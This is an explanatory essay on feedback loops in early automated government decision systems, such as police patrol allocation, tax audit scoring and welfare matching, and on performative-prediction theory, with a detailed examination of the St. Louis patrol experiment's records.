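# Feedback loops in early automated government decision systems, and what they show about AI

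## The early systems and how a decision can change its own data

From the 1960s onward, governments, especially in the United States, used computers to help decide where to send police cars, which tax returns to audit, whose welfare payments to question, which villages in a war were secure, and where to put firehouses and roads. Most of these systems worked from records of past events. Their output influenced what officials did, which produced new records. Sometimes agencies used those records to update the same system or judge how well it was working, so they were partly measuring the effects of their own choices.

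This is a feedback loop, and it can go unnoticed for years because the data may look normal. Engineers who build machine-learning systems, which are programs that fit themselves to past data, now face the same problem. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives hiring, lending and policing as typical cases. The early government systems used simpler arithmetic and left extensive records, so it is easier to see where a loop actually formed and where people only suspected one.

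### What the computers computed

Police patrol allocation was an early use of these systems. From the mid-1960s, the St. Louis police used a computer to forecast calls for service from past calls and to print maps of reported crime. According to the textbook section *Model "On the Road"*, the department's planning office then built a package around a queueing model, which calculates how long callers wait when a given number of cars serves a given flow of calls. Most of the city's district commanders used it, and IBM sold a modified version, which Los Angeles installed. In *Patrol Allocation Methodology for Police Departments*, Chaiken (1975) explained to police administrators how models of this general kind helped planners choose how many cars to have on duty, how to draw patrol beats and how to schedule officers. Commanders and dispatchers acted on the results, and the data that came back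 were records of reported and discovered incidents. Reported incidents are those that members of the public bring to the police, while discovered incidents are in the files only because the department sent an officer to the place and the officer saw them.

At the end of the 1960s, the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, adopted a computer score that ranked tax returns by how likely an audit was to change the tax owed. Staff reviewed the high-scoring returns and chose which to audit, and the auditors' findings became the new data. One useful measure was the no-change rate, the share of audits that left the tax owed unchanged. The agency also kept a random sample of returns, which it selected regardless of score and examined in full.

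Welfare record matching involved hardly any arithmetic. In the late 1970s, federal and state agencies began comparing lists of welfare recipients with payroll files and printing the names that appeared on both. Caseworkers then had to find out whether each person on the printout had undeclared wages. The results that came back were closed cases, reduced payments and money that agencies counted as saved.

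The hamlet score came from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which American officials ran in South Vietnam from 1967. A hamlet is a small settlement within a village. US advisers in each district regularly answered a standard questionnaire about its hamlets. A computer tabulated the answers and, in a later version, combined them into a security grade. Commanders and civilian officials used the grades to follow the war and decide where to focus their efforts. The next round of questionnaires provided new data on the same hamlets.

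Fire and traffic models were planning tools. The City of New York and the RAND Corporation set up a joint research institute in 1969, and its fire models estimated how far engines would have to travel if the city moved or closed a fire company (a crew with its truck). Highway planners used traffic models to forecast trips between the districts of a metropolitan area and sized the roads to fit those forecasts. Planners could later compare the models' forecasts with actual response times and traffic counts.

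These programs generally did not send cars or stop payments on their own. "Automated" then usually meant that a machine produced a score, a map or a list and an official decided what to do about it. The official could follow the printout, ignore it, or use it to defend a choice already made. Chaiken warned planners not to expect the "best" solution from a model, and advised them to use every such method with caution and common sense. Shortly after the Los Angeles police department installed the IBM package, it switched to a "Basic Car Plan", under which calls more often waited for the beat's own car. A standard queueing model assumes that the next free car takes the next call, so the package's waiting times presumably stopped describing what the cars did. A historian who found only the installation record would misjudge the package's influence.

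### Three routes back to the data

A feedback loop exists when a system's decisions change the data that people later use to update or judge that system. Pagan and colleagues note that when a decision alters an outcome, the effect forms a loop only if someone reuses the outcome, for example to retrain or validate the model. A decision can change the data in three ways.

The simplest feedback loop is selective observation, in which the system determines which cases are examined, so data exist only for those cases. A manager who hires only from one college never learns how graduates of other colleges would have done, and after ten years has a lot of evidence about that one college. Lenders likewise see repayment only from people who got a loan. In a variant included in the classification by Pagan and colleagues, people remove themselves from the data. For example, speakers whose accents a voice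 assistant handles badly stop using it, and the maker then collects speech mostly from people whose accents it already handled well.

In an outcome effect, by contrast, the decision changes the thing being predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road. Drivers switch to it and the road fills up, which makes the forecast wrong. An outcome effect can also make a prediction more likely to come true. A lender who thinks a borrower is risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

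A reporting effect occurs when people change what they record because someone uses the record to make decisions or to judge them. A courier whose pay depends on punctuality may mark parcels as delivered before reaching the door. This makes the recorded delivery times earlier without changing when the parcels arrive.

A remedy for one of these three problems may do nothing for another. Auditing a random sample of taxpayers addresses selective observation, because it supplies evidence about people the score would have passed over. Random sampling would not tell a police chief whether extra patrols had reduced crime. The chief would need to compare similar places with and without the patrols. Sampling also helps little if officers write every report with their own performance figures in mind. That problem calls for an independent measure of the outcome, one that neither the system nor its operators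 produce.

The routes can also operate together, and then the data alone may not show which ones are affecting the figures. Suppose a police department sends more cars to a district and recorded crime there goes up. Officers may be discovering incidents that nobody would have reported, or residents may be reporting more because a car is nearby. If the patrols also deter some offenders, actual crime could be falling while recorded crime rises.

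### What a loop is not

Biased starting data is different from a feedback loop, though people often call it one. A score based on decades of lopsided arrest records can be unfair on its first day, before it has influenced any decision. If nobody feeds the results back into the data, the bias stays as it was and there is no loop.

Simulations by Pagan and colleagues show that a feedback loop can either create an imbalance or remove one. In one, users of an online platform left if they received no recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The platform began almost evenly split, with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The second group was on average less interested in the item on offer, and after 10,000 steps it made up only 89 of the 1,000 users. In another simulation, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, but the feedback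 brought in better observations until the bias was close to zero. These are toy models whose conditions the modellers chose, so the numbers are weak evidence about any real platform.

Ordinary error is more common than either. For example, a clerk mistypes an identity number, the match produces the wrong name, and a family loses its payment. That may be a serious injustice, but it becomes part of a loop only if the agency counts the closed case as proof that matching works, or uses it to choose the next names.

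Drift in the world is the hardest of these to tell from a feedback loop. If a factory closes, families move away, or a tax law changes, the data shift after the system starts but would have shifted without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a distribution of data may change over time for many reasons, and that their theory covers only the effect of putting the model to use. A chart of the numbers before and after cannot separate that effect from the rest, but a comparison group may. The St. Louis police set aside one district as a control when they tried out their new patrol methods in another.

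### Prophecies, forecasts and indicators

The idea of a prediction that makes itself true predates these systems. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes it come true. A footnote covers the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Later literature uses other names for the self-fulfilling prophecy. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction", among others, and computer scientists now mostly say "performativity".

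For anyone checking a government system, the most useful part of Merton's essay is his remark that the prophet later cites the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Merton called this "specious validity". In an administrative system it takes the form of circular validation, which means checking a system against data or standards that the system itself has shaped. For example, a tax agency might audit only high-scoring returns, find underpaid tax in many of them and conclude that the score finds the cheats. That check is incomplete because the agency hasn't learned how many of the other returns also underpaid.

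Economists studied the problem in forecasting. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast must fail, since people would act on it and so change the result. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can still be correct. In an invented example, a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60, the candidate will get 57.5 per cent, but a forecast of 58 will be exactly right.

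If the outcome responds to a published forecast without jumps, there is at least one forecast that will come true after publication. This can be shown on a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

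The 1954 argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast, and that a different degree of belief calls for a different forecast. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a jam, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run.

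The 1954 papers also assume that people see the forecast. Taxpayers did not see their audit scores, and residents did not see the patrol maps. These predictions affected them only through the actions of auditors and police patrols. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) complained that writers were using the term "reflexive prediction" for quite distinct phenomena. The distinction matters in practice for government scores because an investigator has to look for the effect in what officials did, since the public had no forecast to react to.

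Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning program can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they help to produce, provided that the forecasts influence only the outcomes and that the outcomes stay within a bounded range. Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose each student in a course passes with exactly the probability that the tutor announces. If the tutor announces 50 per cent for everyone, about half will pass. The forecast matches the results, but it does not show who will pass. If the tutor had announced 100 per cent, everyone would have passed and every forecast would have been right, but the tutor could not learn this from the records of the first forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber, because the data that the model produces never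 contradict it.

By the 1970s, people who evaluated government programmes were worried about this too. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. He called these pessimistic laws. The corrupted number is a reporting effect, while the distorted activity is often an outcome effect.

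Campbell's police example contains both. Some departments judged themselves by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the case, and outsiders could hardly catch them because no independent record of complaints existed. The clearance rate also affected sentencing, because a burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books, possibly including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, private teaching contractors' pay depended on their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on it. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. None of this required a computer, which is a reason to expect the same behaviour around any score that people have cause to care about.

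### When a loop counts as documented

It is easy to tell a convincing story about a loop, and most such stories are at least possible. To call a loop documented takes evidence for each of three links:

1. The output changed decisions. Officials did something they would not otherwise have done because of the score, map or list.
2. The decisions changed the data, by selective observation, an outcome effect or a reporting effect.
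3. Those data returned to the system, either as material for an update or as the yardstick by which someone judged it.

Each link in a feedback loop needs its own evidence. In Los Angeles, the doubt is about the link between the output and the decisions, since the department bought a package and then changed how it dispatched cars. For patrol in general, the doubt is about whether decisions affect the outcome. Chaiken wrote in 1975 that nobody could say with any certainty what would happen to crime rates if a department doubled or halved its patrol cars. Anyone who claimed at that time that computer-directed patrols were lowering crime, and so altering the next forecast, was guessing. The case for selective observation was stronger, because officers cannot discover incidents in streets they do not visit, but it still requires evidence that the model's data included incidents officers discovered.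 A model that used only telephone calls from the public would be much less exposed to this effect.

The best evidence that a decision is shaping its own data usually comes from changing the decision and seeing whether the data change too. Merton gave an example from the American labour movement. White unionists excluded Black workers from their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and the unionists counted this as confirmation. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. However, he gave no figures, and new labour laws and a war economy in the same years may account for some of the change.

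When investigators trace a feedback loop, the step they most easily take for granted is that data changed by a decision were later used to revise or defend the system that made it. Evidence of that use appears in the list of inputs for a new version of a formula, the dates of the records used to build it, and the table in a budget request that shows the programme is working. A highway forecast may have drawn thousands of drivers onto a new road, but if planners never used the later traffic counts to revise or defend the model, there was no feedback loop.

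## Predicting whether a loop grows, settles or fades

If the data return to the system, the loop's course depends on how strongly they respond to the system's output. Some loops move a figure further from the truth at every update, some settle at a wrong level, and some die out. Two models simple enough to work out by hand show the difference.

### Two districts and one file

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used an urn model from probability theory to study how police allocate patrols between two districts. The urn holds balls of two colours, with one colour for each district. Each day the department draws a ball, sends an officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of that colour. The balls represent the discovered incidents on file, so a district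 with more of them gets more visits.

If two districts, North and South, have equal crime rates and start with one ball each, the first discovery is equally likely to come from either. If it comes from North, North then has two of the three balls, and the chance that the next discovery also comes from North is two in three. If it does, the chance for the third is three in four. The first three discoveries all come from the same district half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer chose between districts by tossing a coin each morning. In the long run the districts' shares of the balls settle, and because the urn started with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

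When the starting file is longer, chance matters less and the initial imbalance persists. Suppose the file holds 60 incidents from North and 40 from South, and the department sends out 100 patrols a round in those proportions. Crime is the same in both places, and half the patrols in each find an incident. On average, the first round adds 30 incidents in North and 20 in South, bringing the totals to 90 and 60, and the second brings them to 120 and 80. North's share stays at 60 per cent in every round. The loop does not grow, but it preserves the original error and adds new records that appear to support it.

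In the next example the rates differ slightly, so that 100 patrols would discover 60 incidents in North but only 50 in South. The file starts even, with 50 incidents for each. A department that wanted to patrol in proportion to crime would send 54.5 per cent of its cars to North. The table gives North's average share after each round under two ways of keeping the file.

| After round | Whole file counts | Only the last round counts |
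|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 55.2% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 86.1% |
| 100 | about 66% | over 99.9% |

Both columns end at 100 per cent. North does have more crime, but the difference is only a fifth, and the department ends up patrolling nowhere else. Ensign and colleagues proved that this runaway occurs and linked its severity to the gap between the two crime rates. The speed depends on how much old data the department keeps. If a round is a month, the department with the short file sends North more than 85 per cent of its patrols within a year. The one with the long file takes over eight years to reach 66 per cent, which is slow enough that the drift is easy to mistake for a real change in the city.

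### Adding reported incidents and correcting the count

Reported incidents enter the file from both districts, wherever the patrol cars are. Adding 6 reports a round from North and 5 from South, in line with the true crime rates, makes North's share settle at about 73 per cent instead of going to 100 per cent. With ten times as many reports, it settles at about 57 per cent, slightly above the proportionate 54.5 per cent because part of the file still depends on where the patrols go. Ensign and colleagues also concluded that reports weaken the runaway feedback but cannot remove it on their own. If the two crime rates are equal, though, even a few reports gradually pull this model back to an even split.

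The arithmetic assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, pointed out that research on these loops had concentrated on crime that police discover themselves and offered little insight into models that use victims' reports. Their simulation of Bogotá predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there actually was. This error came from the starting data rather than a loop, because the simulation did not include patrols.

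Ensign and colleagues corrected the runaway by changing the data that go into the model, not the model itself. The more often the department visits a district, the less each discovery there should count. One way is to multiply each discovery by the share of patrols that went to the other district. With 60 patrols in North and 40 in South, officers discover 36 and 20 incidents on average, a ratio of 1.8. After weighting, these become 36 × 0.4 = 14.4 and 20 × 0.6 = 12, a ratio of 1.2, which is the true ratio of crime in the two districts. The weighted ratio is 1.2 for any other split of the patrols as well, so the file moves towards the proportionate share and stays there.

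The correction needs a record of where the patrols went, including those that found nothing. It also needs some patrols in every district. If South gets none, there are no discoveries there to weight, so the correction can't produce an estimate for it. A random audit sample guards against the same gap in tax data.

### A forecast that moves its own outcome

The second model tracks a single number instead of two districts. An inspection office forecasts the violations it will record in a district each week and assigns inspectors to match. Public complaints bring in 10 violations a week whatever the office does, and the extra inspectors find one more for every two violations forecast. The outcome is therefore *a* + *b* × forecast, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5. After each week, the office refits its model by using that week's outcome as the next forecast.

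If the office starts with a forecast of 10, it records 15. It then forecasts 15 and records 17.5, then forecasts 17.5 and records 18.75. The forecast approaches 20, and the gap halves each time. When the office forecasts 20, it also records 20, so a reviewer who compares the two finds no error, even though the office would have recorded 10 without the extra inspections.

The level where forecast and outcome agree is *a*/(1 − *b*), and each refit multiplies the distance from that level by *b*. Other values of *b* give very different histories:

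| *b* | First five forecasts | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, 19.4 | settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4, 41.0 | settles at 100, slowly |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | swings, then settles at 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | swings for ever |

A negative *b* means a high forecast lowers the outcome, for instance because inspectors deter violations. If *b* is below −1, the swings in the outcome get wider each round until something outside the model stops them.

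*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analysed a general form of this model and showed that *b* can be calculated from three successive forecasts by dividing the second change by the first. If the forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, the changes are 5 and 2.5, so *b* is 0.5, and the uninfluenced level is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. An agency that has kept its old forecasts could try this in an afternoon, without waiting for the loop to settle.

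It would be a rough first test because the method assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant. Suppose there is no loop and violations rise by one a week because the district is growing. The forecasts run 10, 11, 12, so the two changes are equal and the calculation gives a *b* of 1, which would mean a powerful loop. Hardt notes that the ratio doesn't isolate the feedback when the surroundings change too. Random noise in the counts also distorts the ratio. A comparison district helps, as it does with any drift.

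Feedback can also rank places in the wrong order if it is stronger in some than in others. If one district has an uninfluenced level of 10 and a *b* of 0.5, and another has a level of 12 and a *b* of 0.2, refitting takes the first to 20 and the second to 15. The first district then looks worse despite having fewer violations, only because inspectors there find more when the office sends them.

Hardt's main result concerns strong positive feedback, where *b* is above 1 and ordinary refitting makes the forecasts grow without limit. A penalty on large forecasts, called regularisation, can stop this growth. If *a* = 10, *b* = 1.2 and the penalty halves every new forecast, the forecasts settle at 12.5. But the office then records 25 violations, twice the forecast. In Hardt's analysis, the forecasts still rank cases correctly by the part of the outcome that the model does not influence, provided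 that the feedback is equally strong for all of them. The ranking is good enough for choosing which videos to show first, but the forecasts are a poor basis for setting a budget or a staffing level.

Hardt illustrates the point with clicks that depend 90 per cent on a platform's own ranking and 10 per cent on the quality of the item. Repeated refitting would still find the quality in the end, because quality is independent of the ranking. The urn without reports behaves differently because incidents are recorded only where patrols go. Reported incidents enter the data independently of patrols, so even a few of them keep North's share below 100 per cent.

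### The general condition

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper that founded this line of research, also titled *Performative Prediction*, proved a rule of the same kind for models with many parameters. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work it would take to turn one into the other, as if both were heaps of earth.
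- The smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction.
- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best fit.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated refitting leads to the same stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the inspection example, β equals γ and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition is that *b* lies between −1 and 1.

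The condition is tight: Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues could construct a failure for each assumption they dropped. In one example, the loss has no curvature, and the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. These are worst cases. A loop that breaks the condition may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

Settling can also take a long time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) restates the result and warns that convergence slows as feedback strength nears 1. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), modellers in practice stop refitting once the updates fall below a threshold. But the forecast can still be far from settling when updates are small. With a *b* of 0.9, it still has 9 to go after an update of 1.

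### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting it returns the same model. The best model, which this literature calls "performatively optimal", has the smallest error when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce. Refitting doesn't make that comparison, because it tests every candidate on data from the model already in use.

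Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show the gap with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because heads then comes up 75 per cent of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3 per cent raises the chance of heads only to 76.7 per cent, so it is visibly too high. Its average squared error is still smaller, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable.

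"Best" here refers only to prediction error. An agency that tried to minimize this error would have a reason to push people towards whatever outcome is easiest to forecast, and few people would consider that good government. If the agency cares about health or safety, it has to include them in the loss function.

When feedback is weak, the stable model is close to the best one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most a constant times ε/γ. With stronger feedback that bound is too loose to be much use, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stressed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from the best. Perdomo used an extreme case to prove that forecasts can match outcomes and still be nearly useless. In it, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point less often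 if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates between 50 per cent and slightly more matches the outcomes almost perfectly but has a squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. Always forecasting zero would give an error of 0.01.

### Why good accuracy cannot rule out a loop

Good accuracy on data gathered after deployment cannot rule out a loop. The office that forecasts 20 and records 20 would pass any accuracy test on its current data, and so would the department that sends 60 per cent of its patrols to North and finds 60 per cent of its incidents there.

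A model's accuracy after deployment cannot rule out harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical case. A hospital has been offering radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it starts treating only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model separates short survivors from long survivors even better than before. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the usual measure of this separation by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for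 perfect separation.

They also proved an odd result about calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated on the old data and stays well calibrated once doctors act on its predictions, either the treatments did not change or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. In that setting, a useful model should become less well calibrated after launch.

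The first weeks after launch are therefore the most informative for someone tracing a loop. The inspection office forecast 10 and recorded 15, and that miss of 5 was the clearest evidence of the loop, because each refit made the miss smaller. An agency that overwrites its old model and keeps only the latest accuracy figures loses that evidence. But drift can also cause a miss at launch, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and withholding it from others.

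### Where agencies depart from the models

Agencies usually apply a cutoff to scores rather than act in proportion to them. For example, they send cars to the ten top-ranked areas or audit everyone above a set score. A cutoff can make a loop much more severe than the urn model suggests. If North and South have equal crime but North has 51 incidents on file and South has 49, a department that sends every patrol to the district with more incidents will record nothing new in South from the first round on.

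Cutoffs also break the 2020 condition, because a tiny change in the model can move a person across the line and change the outcome a lot. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. If the model is repeatedly refitted on the latest outcome, its forecast flips between 0 and 1 for ever, and no stable forecast exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can get extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

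Farina and Perdomo proved that an agency can reach stability with no assumption about how people respond, if it picks at random among the successive models of a suitable learning method. Refitting on all past data can be such a method, but refitting on only the latest round is not. In the flipping example, an office that starts with a forecast of 0 and then uses the average of all past outcomes will forecast 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, approaching one half. The result removes the most restrictive assumption in the earlier theory and helps explain why many deployed systems do not develop runaway feedback. The stable mixture of models is not necessarily a good one, and a public agency would have to defend giving two identical people different scores because it had drawn different models for them.

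Simulations with real crime records give more mixed results than the urn. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of allocating patrols over 300 simulated days, using data from Baltimore. Hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where past records are densest, also produced a feedback loop. The newer predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the ranking. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had found. The urn explains why patrols become concentrated, but the place where this happens depends on the city's records.

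The models also assume that a loop can run for as many rounds as it takes to reach its limit. An agency that revises its formula every few years may never get close to that limit, so the first three or four rounds matter more to it. The 2020 theory also assumes that using the same model twice would produce the same data both times. But residents who have stopped calling the police, or inspectors who have learned which doors to knock on, will not behave as they did the first time.

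A single *b* can also hide two opposing effects. Suppose each forecast violation leads inspectors to discover 0.5 more violations but deters 0.4. The net *b* is 0.1, so the loop looks harmless in the totals, even though the inspectors are changing both which violations occur and which are recorded. If deterrence wore off, *b* would rise to 0.5. To separate the two effects, an investigator needs to know which violations the public reported and which the inspectors discovered.

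## Tracing which data a system produces: police patrol

The remedy for a feedback loop depends on which records the system helped to create, so an investigator first has to ask who produced each input. In police work, that may be a resident who calls, an officer who sees something, or a dispatcher who follows a rule. American patrol allocation from about 1964 to 1976 is a good case to practise on because departments and their consultants described their inputs in detail.

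### Hazard formulas

Before computers, many police departments divided their officers among districts with a hazard formula. It added up each district's share of crimes, calls and sometimes arrests, using weights that administrators chose. O. W. Wilson, a police administrator, wrote one for St. Louis in 1958. According to *Police and Computer Technology* (Colton, 1977), his formula used each area's size and its share of service calls and inspections.

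Patrols can change some of these factors more than others. A district's size stays the same wherever the cars go, and most calls come from residents. But officers can make inspections and arrests only where they are present.

Suppose two districts, North and South, make equal numbers of calls, and a formula allocates patrol cars by giving equal weight to each district's share of calls and its share of inspections. North had 60 per cent of last year's inspections, so it gets 55 per cent of the cars. If each district's share of inspections then matches its share of cars, North gets 52.5 per cent the year after and 51.3 per cent the year after that. The error fades because half the formula depends on calls, which are evenly split. But if each car in North carries out 50 per cent more inspections than a car in South, North's allocation settles at about 59 per cent, even though the two districts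 call equally often.

The weight a hazard formula gives to officers' own records therefore determines the strength of the loop. An investigator who finds such a formula should look up that weight first, and then find out how often the department updated the counts, because there is no loop if nobody recalculates the formula.

### How the St. Louis forecasts worked

Robert Shumate and Richard Crowther, who designed the St. Louis model, divided patrol into two problems in *Quantitative Methods for Optimizing the Allocation of Police Resources* (1966). The first is how much police time it takes to deal with events as they happen. The second is where cars should go to prevent crime, which they considered harder because nobody could easily measure how much crime a moving car prevented.

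For the first problem, Shumate and Crowther imagined a beat with 800 events a year between noon and 2 p.m. That is only 0.018 events a minute, and one car can easily handle the total work. But if each event takes 25 minutes and events occur at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that another will occur before the car is free. They argued that the police have little control over when such demands arise and must adjust to them. If they are right, calls cannot form a feedback loop, so their assumption needs testing.

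The St. Louis police department installed its computer in November 1964 for about a million dollars. Colton reports that the department took up patrol forecasting partly to justify the expense. According to the catalogue summary of *Allocation of Patrol Manpower Resources in the St. Louis Police Department* (McEwen, 1968), the aim was to assign officers to match the changing demand for their services. The department used a federal grant of $170,482 to try the new methods in its Ninth District from 2 January to 9 July 1967. The Seventh District kept the old methods as a control.

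The forecasts were based on dispatch tickets, which recorded the time, place and type of each assignment and how long it took. Once a week, a program updated the average number of calls of each type in each small area of the city. It used exponential smoothing, which mixes the latest count with the old average:

new average = *α* × (this week's calls ÷ seasonal factor) + (1 − *α*) × old average

The coefficient *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the average follow recent weeks more closely. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and the old average is 800 calls a week. The district has just had 990 calls, in a week when calls usually run 10 per cent above average. The adjusted count is 990 ÷ 1.1 = 900, and the new average is 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 800 = 820.

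To forecast a later week, the program multiplied the average by that week's seasonal factor. If the factor is 1.05, the forecast is 861 calls, or 5.1 an hour. The program then multiplied this hourly average by a separate factor for each of the week's 168 hours. If the factor for Friday at 10 p.m. is 1.8, the forecast for that hour is 9.2 calls.

A second program calculated how many cars would keep delays acceptable. Suppose it expects six calls in an hour and each takes 30 minutes on average, which makes three car-hours of work. Three cars would be enough only if the calls arrived at perfectly convenient times. With random arrivals the queue would grow without limit, so the district needs spare cars:

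| Cars answering calls | Chance that a call has to wait |
|---|---|
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 7 | 4% |

Planners used these results to draw beats with similar workloads. In the Ninth District, two-officer cars answered the calls in those beats, and the guidelines discouraged them from starting work of their own. The remaining cars did preventive patrol. The district sent them where it expected crime, using in part computer-printed maps that shaded each area by its number of robberies, assaults, burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. New maps came out every nine days and covered the latest 21 days.

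### Which records the police helped to produce

Crowther also wrote the quantitative evaluation, in the second volume of *Allocation of Patrol Manpower Resources in the Saint Louis Police Department*. The evaluation gives counts for the six months before the test and the six months of the test, so readers can see which records changed when the patrols changed.

| Record | Who mainly produces it | Use | Ninth District (test) | Seventh District (control) |
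|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that a dispatcher sent a car to | Residents who call | Call forecasts | 13,746 → 13,027 | 19,082 → 17,381 |
| Assists, when a dispatcher sent a second car | Dispatchers | Call forecasts | 7,143 → 1,961 | 8,232 → 7,838 |
| Serious ("index") crimes | Victims, and some officers | Crime maps, evaluation | 2,142 → 2,369 | 2,582 → 2,365 |
| Field interrogation reports | Officers | Evaluation | 3,437 → 3,459 | 3,550 → 2,085 |

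Incidents fell slightly in both districts, which fits Shumate and Crowther's assumption that calls mostly come from outside the system. Assists fell by 73 per cent in the test district and hardly changed in the control district. Dispatchers had often sent a second car because the first held only one officer, and two-officer cars removed that need. Assist tickets went into the same weekly update as the other tickets. A forecast that combined them with residents' calls would have shown a large fall in public demand that never happened.

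Under the new patrols, the average time per incident also fell by about a quarter in the Ninth District, again because of the two-officer cars. Colton reports that planners noticed the shorter times in the first three-week period and reduced the number of beats for the second, which gave each car more work.

In the best-documented feedback in the St. Louis records, a decision changed the data, and planners used the new data to revise the next decision. This feedback was harmless because the saving in time was real. The rule that cars should carry two officers came from the project's organisers rather than a forecast, so the model's output did not start the loop.

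The preventive patrols were more exposed to a feedback loop. Their maps counted only the latest 21 days, and the urn model of patrols shows that a short record drifts fastest if its incidents come from patrols. Most incidents in the St. Louis record did not. For the first half of 1967, analysts collected records of 783 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in which officers had made an arrest on the spot. By comparison, the city recorded 50,940 crimes in the broader class of serious crimes in 1966, or about 25,500 per half-year.

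This suggests that discovered incidents made up about 3 per cent of the file, although the categories do not match exactly. At that level, moving an extra 10 per cent of the patrols into an area would add only about 0.3 percentage points to its share of the map. The estimate leaves out residents who report more because they see more police, so the true effect could be larger.

The evidence that the maps changed patrols is weak too. Crowther could not test how useful they were, because commanders also relied on other information when they assigned the preventive cars. An investigator would need a log of where the cars went before and after each map arrived.

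### What the St. Louis evaluation found

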